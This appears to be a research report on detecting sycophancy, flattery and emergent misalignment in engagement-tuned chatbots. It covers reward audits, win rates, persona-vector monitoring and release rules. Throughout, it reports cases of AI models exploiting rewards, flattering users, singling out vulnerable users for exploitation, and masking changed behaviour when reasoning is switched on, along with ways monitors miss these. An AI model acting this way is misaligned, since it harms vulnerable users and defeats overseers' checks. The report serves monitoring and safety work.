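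Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions containing a hint. They rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the hints in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests, presumably because following hints had often led to a reward.

The equation is exact for any trait that can be scored from the text alone, so the experiment mainly tested whether a sample of replies gives a good estimate, and it did. A company could use the same calculation to track flattery during a training run, and could rescore one set of replies under the old and new models instead of judging a fresh set. But the calculation needs the model from after the training step, so it can only detect drift as it happens, not forecast it.

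### Varying the weight on engagement

An audit shows which direction a reward will push a chatbot, but not how far. To measure the size of the effect, a company can train several versions that differ only in the weight on engagement, then plot harm against that weight. Meta tested only three weights in its heart experiment. Five or six would give a clearer curve, and a control version with the same weight on an unrelated goal would show how much of the harm comes from diluting the other rewards.

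The company should plot harm against the weight given to engagement, with separate curves for refusal, care for the user, and tests with simulated vulnerable users. If harm rises gradually, the company can choose a weight by deciding how much harm it will accept. If harm stays level and then jumps, the company should keep the weight well below the jump, because the jump may come at a lower weight with the next batch of data. If harm stays level throughout, the result is reassuring only if the tests could have detected a rise.

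*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to check that. The first step is a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. Any difference between them is noise, and in Kaplan's tests of self-interested behaviour it was typically about 3 percentage points. The second step is to calculate the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. If the standard error is 2 points, the test will often miss changes smaller than 5.6 points. Halving that threshold takes four times as many questions.

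A report of "no change" should also include the size of the change the test could have missed. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, good behaviour fell by 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.2 to a rise of 1.4. Reporting no change would have hidden a possible decline of 3 points. Kaplan also found in a preliminary run that an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed level while two of them shifted clearly.

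Training a separate version at each weight takes a lot of computing time. Han and colleagues used 256 high-end processors for one to two days to train each version. Testing six weights, with two runs each to measure how much results vary between identical runs, would occupy the same machines for 12 to 24 days. Trying the weights on a small model first would take less computing time but could be misleading, since Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models exploited vulnerable users less in one setting and more in two others.

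A company could reduce the cost of these tests by estimating the engagement of each version in a sweep without showing it to users. Han and colleagues scored ten earlier models' replies to 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average predicted chance of a heart correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts. However, none of those models had been trained to earn hearts, and the prediction may be less accurate for models that have learned to exploit it.

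Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues suggest in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) that a company may not need to test sycophancy in every subject. They fine-tuned five models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then asked them about finance, security and sports. The models became about as sycophantic in the new subjects as in the one they had trained on. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth model's rates well, with a median R² of 0.94 (1 would be perfect). The median R² was only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

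This shortcut works across subjects but may not work across users. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their models to imitate openly sycophantic answers, whereas Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot trained on approval can single out vulnerable users.

### Win rates and verbal habits

During training, a company can measure how often a reward model scores the new version's replies above the old version's. This win rate is more informative when a second reward model, trained on different data, scores the same replies. Both win rates should rise if the chatbot has really improved, but the second may not if the chatbot has instead learned to exploit a weakness in the first reward model. Meta saw such a gap between the win rates for version 12 of its characters, and engagement with that version was then disappointing.

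Reward models also go out of date. Nie and colleagues report that a model trained on data up to November 2024 agreed with annotators on only 55% of comparisons in a batch collected from live chats the following month. Guessing would give 50%. A model whose training included that batch agreed on 67% of test comparisons from it.

After version 12, Meta aimed to keep win rates below 65%. This limit can reduce over-optimization, but it is meant to protect engagement, and harm can rise while win rates stay below it. Both of Meta's reward models learned from comparisons of how engaging replies were. If annotators in both groups enjoy flattery, a more flattering version might win 58% of the time under each model, well below the limit and with no gap between the two models. To detect the harm, Meta would need another reward model, trained on raters' judgments of whether a reply was good for the user.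 A version that won 58% of comparisons on engagement but 45% on the user's interests would deserve investigation.

Han and colleagues propose using predicted hearts to decide whether to release a model, alongside separate checks for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. The prediction would block the release of a model that users liked less, so using it alone would favour a cheerful, flattering model over a more candid one.

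Simple counts of words and symbols can provide another warning. Meta tracks features like emojis, reply length and stock phrases in the replies that annotators prefer and reject, then checks the chatbot for them after each stage of training. A company worried about how its chatbot treats users could also count praise, immediate agreement and attempts to prolong a conversation. Such counts can reveal a change before readers notice it. In the heart experiment, goodbyes nearly tripled in the moderate version, although researchers who read its conversations saw no obvious exploitation of the reward.

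Counts can also reveal habits that an audit of the reward would miss. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before their reward model scored it, so it couldn't reward them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. The engineers attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Flattery could spread the same way if the training conversations already contained a lot of it.

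A count can't tell deserved praise from flattery, so a rise is a reason to read the replies, not proof of harm.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A *persona vector* is a direction in these numbers that tracks a trait such as sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to compute one. The model answers the same questions under two opposite instructions, for example to flatter the user and to be candid. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended behaviour. The researchers then average the activations at one layer over each group of remaining answers and subtract:

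v = h₊ − h₋

where h₊ is the average for the flattering answers and h₋ the average for the candid ones. To check that the vector affects behaviour, they add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing and see whether the answers become more flattering.

Researchers follow a model through training by giving each saved version the same neutral prompts and measuring how far its average activations have moved along the vector. This works only if the vector keeps its meaning as the model changes. Encouragingly, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors computed very early in a model's original training still influenced the finished chatbot.

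Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested how well such readings detect harmful changes. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on various datasets, some containing harmful advice, and tracked seven traits, including sycophancy, honesty and harmlessness. They then used a statistical model to predict from the seven readings how often the chatbot would give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects.

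| Readings used | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven safety-related traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil" vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Seven directions for traits unrelated to safety, including warmth and humour, missed 37% of the dangerous versions. A company that uses such directions to adjust a persona's style therefore can't rely on them to detect whether the persona is becoming harmful.

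The readings gave little advance notice. Of 24 training runs that turned dangerous, four set off the alarm before their behaviour changed, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The main advantage of the readings is that they take little enough compute to repeat every few steps, so a company can save its full tests for versions that set off the alarm. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, which made them less wasteful than false alarms in safe runs would have been.

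When a chatbot reasons before answering, its answers may hide a change that shows up in internal readings or in answers given without reasoning. Kaplan fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model avoided seeking extra resources or power for itself about as often as a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, its rate of good behaviour was 30 points lower. The internal readings moved steadily as the share of harmful advice increased. Kaplan took those readings with reasoning switched off, so a company could have got the same warning by testing the model's answers in both modes.

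A reading that works in one training setup can fail in another. Nghiem and colleagues' method missed every dangerous version of a larger Qwen model until they recalibrated it, and it still missed 16% afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a comparison in which movement along a persona direction shrank as fine-tuning adjusted the model more freely, and reversed when fine-tuning could change all of the model's parameters. Some movement is also unrelated to the trait being trained. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), 24 models were each fine-tuned to show a different trait, and about half of each model's internal shift was in a direction common to all of them. A company should therefore compare its new persona with a model fine-tuned on neutral data, as well as with the original model.

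Evidence for using these readings on engagement tuning is still indirect. Nghiem and colleagues predicted broad misalignment after supervised fine-tuning, not flattery after reinforcement learning. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes, as future work, tracking how data meant to shape a model's character moves it along persona directions. Average readings on neutral prompts could also miss a chatbot that flatters only vulnerable users, so some prompts should include signs of distress or dependence.

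Persona vectors may be more immediately useful for finding the cause of a problem. *Concept Influence* (2026) compares ways of finding the training examples that make a model more sycophantic. Methods based on these vectors did better than influence functions, an established technique for estimating how each example affects a model. A company that saw sycophancy rising could use the vector-based methods to choose which examples to inspect or remove.

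### Turning measurements into a decision

These warnings protect users only if they can stop a release. The company should set its limits on harm before the A/B test, when nobody yet knows how much a strict limit would reduce engagement. Once managers have seen a large gain, they have a reason to argue that going slightly over the limit doesn't matter.

The limits should apply to the level of harm as well as the change since the last version. Otherwise a company that allowed one extra percentage point per release could add ten points in ten releases. A starting model may also have the problem already. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes one that scored high on sycophancy tests before it learned from preference data, which then changed its scores only slightly. A developer who checked only that change would have missed the sycophancy.

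Suppose two new versions pass their tests with simulated users and enter a month-long A/B test. The company scores a sample of conversations, tests both versions on a fixed set of harmful requests, and asks users whether they use the chatbot more than they would like. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | Limit | Current version | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
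| Change in weekly return visits | None | – | +4.0% | +1.5% |
| Harmful requests answered | 3% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Conversations with a harmful reply, all users | 5% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Conversations with a harmful reply, vulnerable users | 8% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 6.5% |
| Users who say they use it too much | 12% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

Version B has the largest engagement gain, refuses harmful requests slightly more reliably than the current version and stays within the limit for users as a whole. It fails because of how it responds to vulnerable users and because too many people say they use it more than they want to. If one conversation in 300 involves a vulnerable user, the rise from 6% to 15% in those conversations adds only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. Version C passes, though its engagement gain is smaller.

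The rule should compare the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval. With 2,000 conversations involving vulnerable users, version C's true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6%, which is still under the limit. With only 200, it could be almost 10%, and the company would have to collect more evidence before releasing the version. If the rule used only the measured rate, a company could test very little and pass by luck. During the A/B test, the company should also stop showing a version to users as soon as it is clearly over a limit.

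Surveys catch some problems that usage figures miss, but they don't catch flattery that people believe. A month is also too short to reveal harm that builds up slowly. After release, the company can keep a small, randomly chosen *holdout group* on the old version for six months or more and compare its survey answers and continued use with everyone else's. The holdout has to end early if the old version turns out to be more harmful.

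Testers need the authority to act on problems that no measure covers. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to block releases over such problems but didn't specify who could do so. A tester's written objection could pause the release until someone has tested the specific concern, which would be more practical than giving every tester a permanent veto. A reviewer outside the product team could then decide whether to proceed, and would have to record the reasons for overruling the tester.

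### What the rule would cost

More checks mean more false alarms. If a harmless version has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent checks, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. With 20 checks, the chance is 64%. Repeating a failed check with new prompts would remove most false alarms, but it delays the release and gives a harmful version another chance to pass. The rules also need to limit needless refusals, or engineers will find it easiest to meet the limits on harm by making the chatbot overcautious.

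The company also gives up some growth in return visits, 2.5 percentage points in the invented example. A competitor without such a rule might release something like version B. Users may protest, as some did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, though how many would leave is unknown.

The loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to reduce. To report results for vulnerable users, a company has to identify them, which means looking for signs of distress, illness or dependence in private conversations. It could recruit volunteers instead, but the most vulnerable people may be the least likely to volunteer. If it does classify ordinary conversations, it should use the labels only for the test and then delete them.

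Leaving such labels in the chatbot's memory could do harm. Williams and colleagues' model used notes about users to select which ones to exploit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. But Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models playing a therapist behaved better when told that a user was vulnerable, so a company should test the effect before ruling such notes out.

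Automatic classification also makes the results less reliable. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of conversations with vulnerable users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one conversation in 300 involves a vulnerable user, only about 23% of the flagged conversations will involve one. Version B's rate of harm in the flagged group would be about 6.7% instead of 15%, so it would wrongly meet the 8% limit. To correct this, people would have to check the flagged conversations. Confirming 2,000 conversations with vulnerable users would mean reading about 8,600 private conversations for each version, most of them from people who weren't vulnerable.
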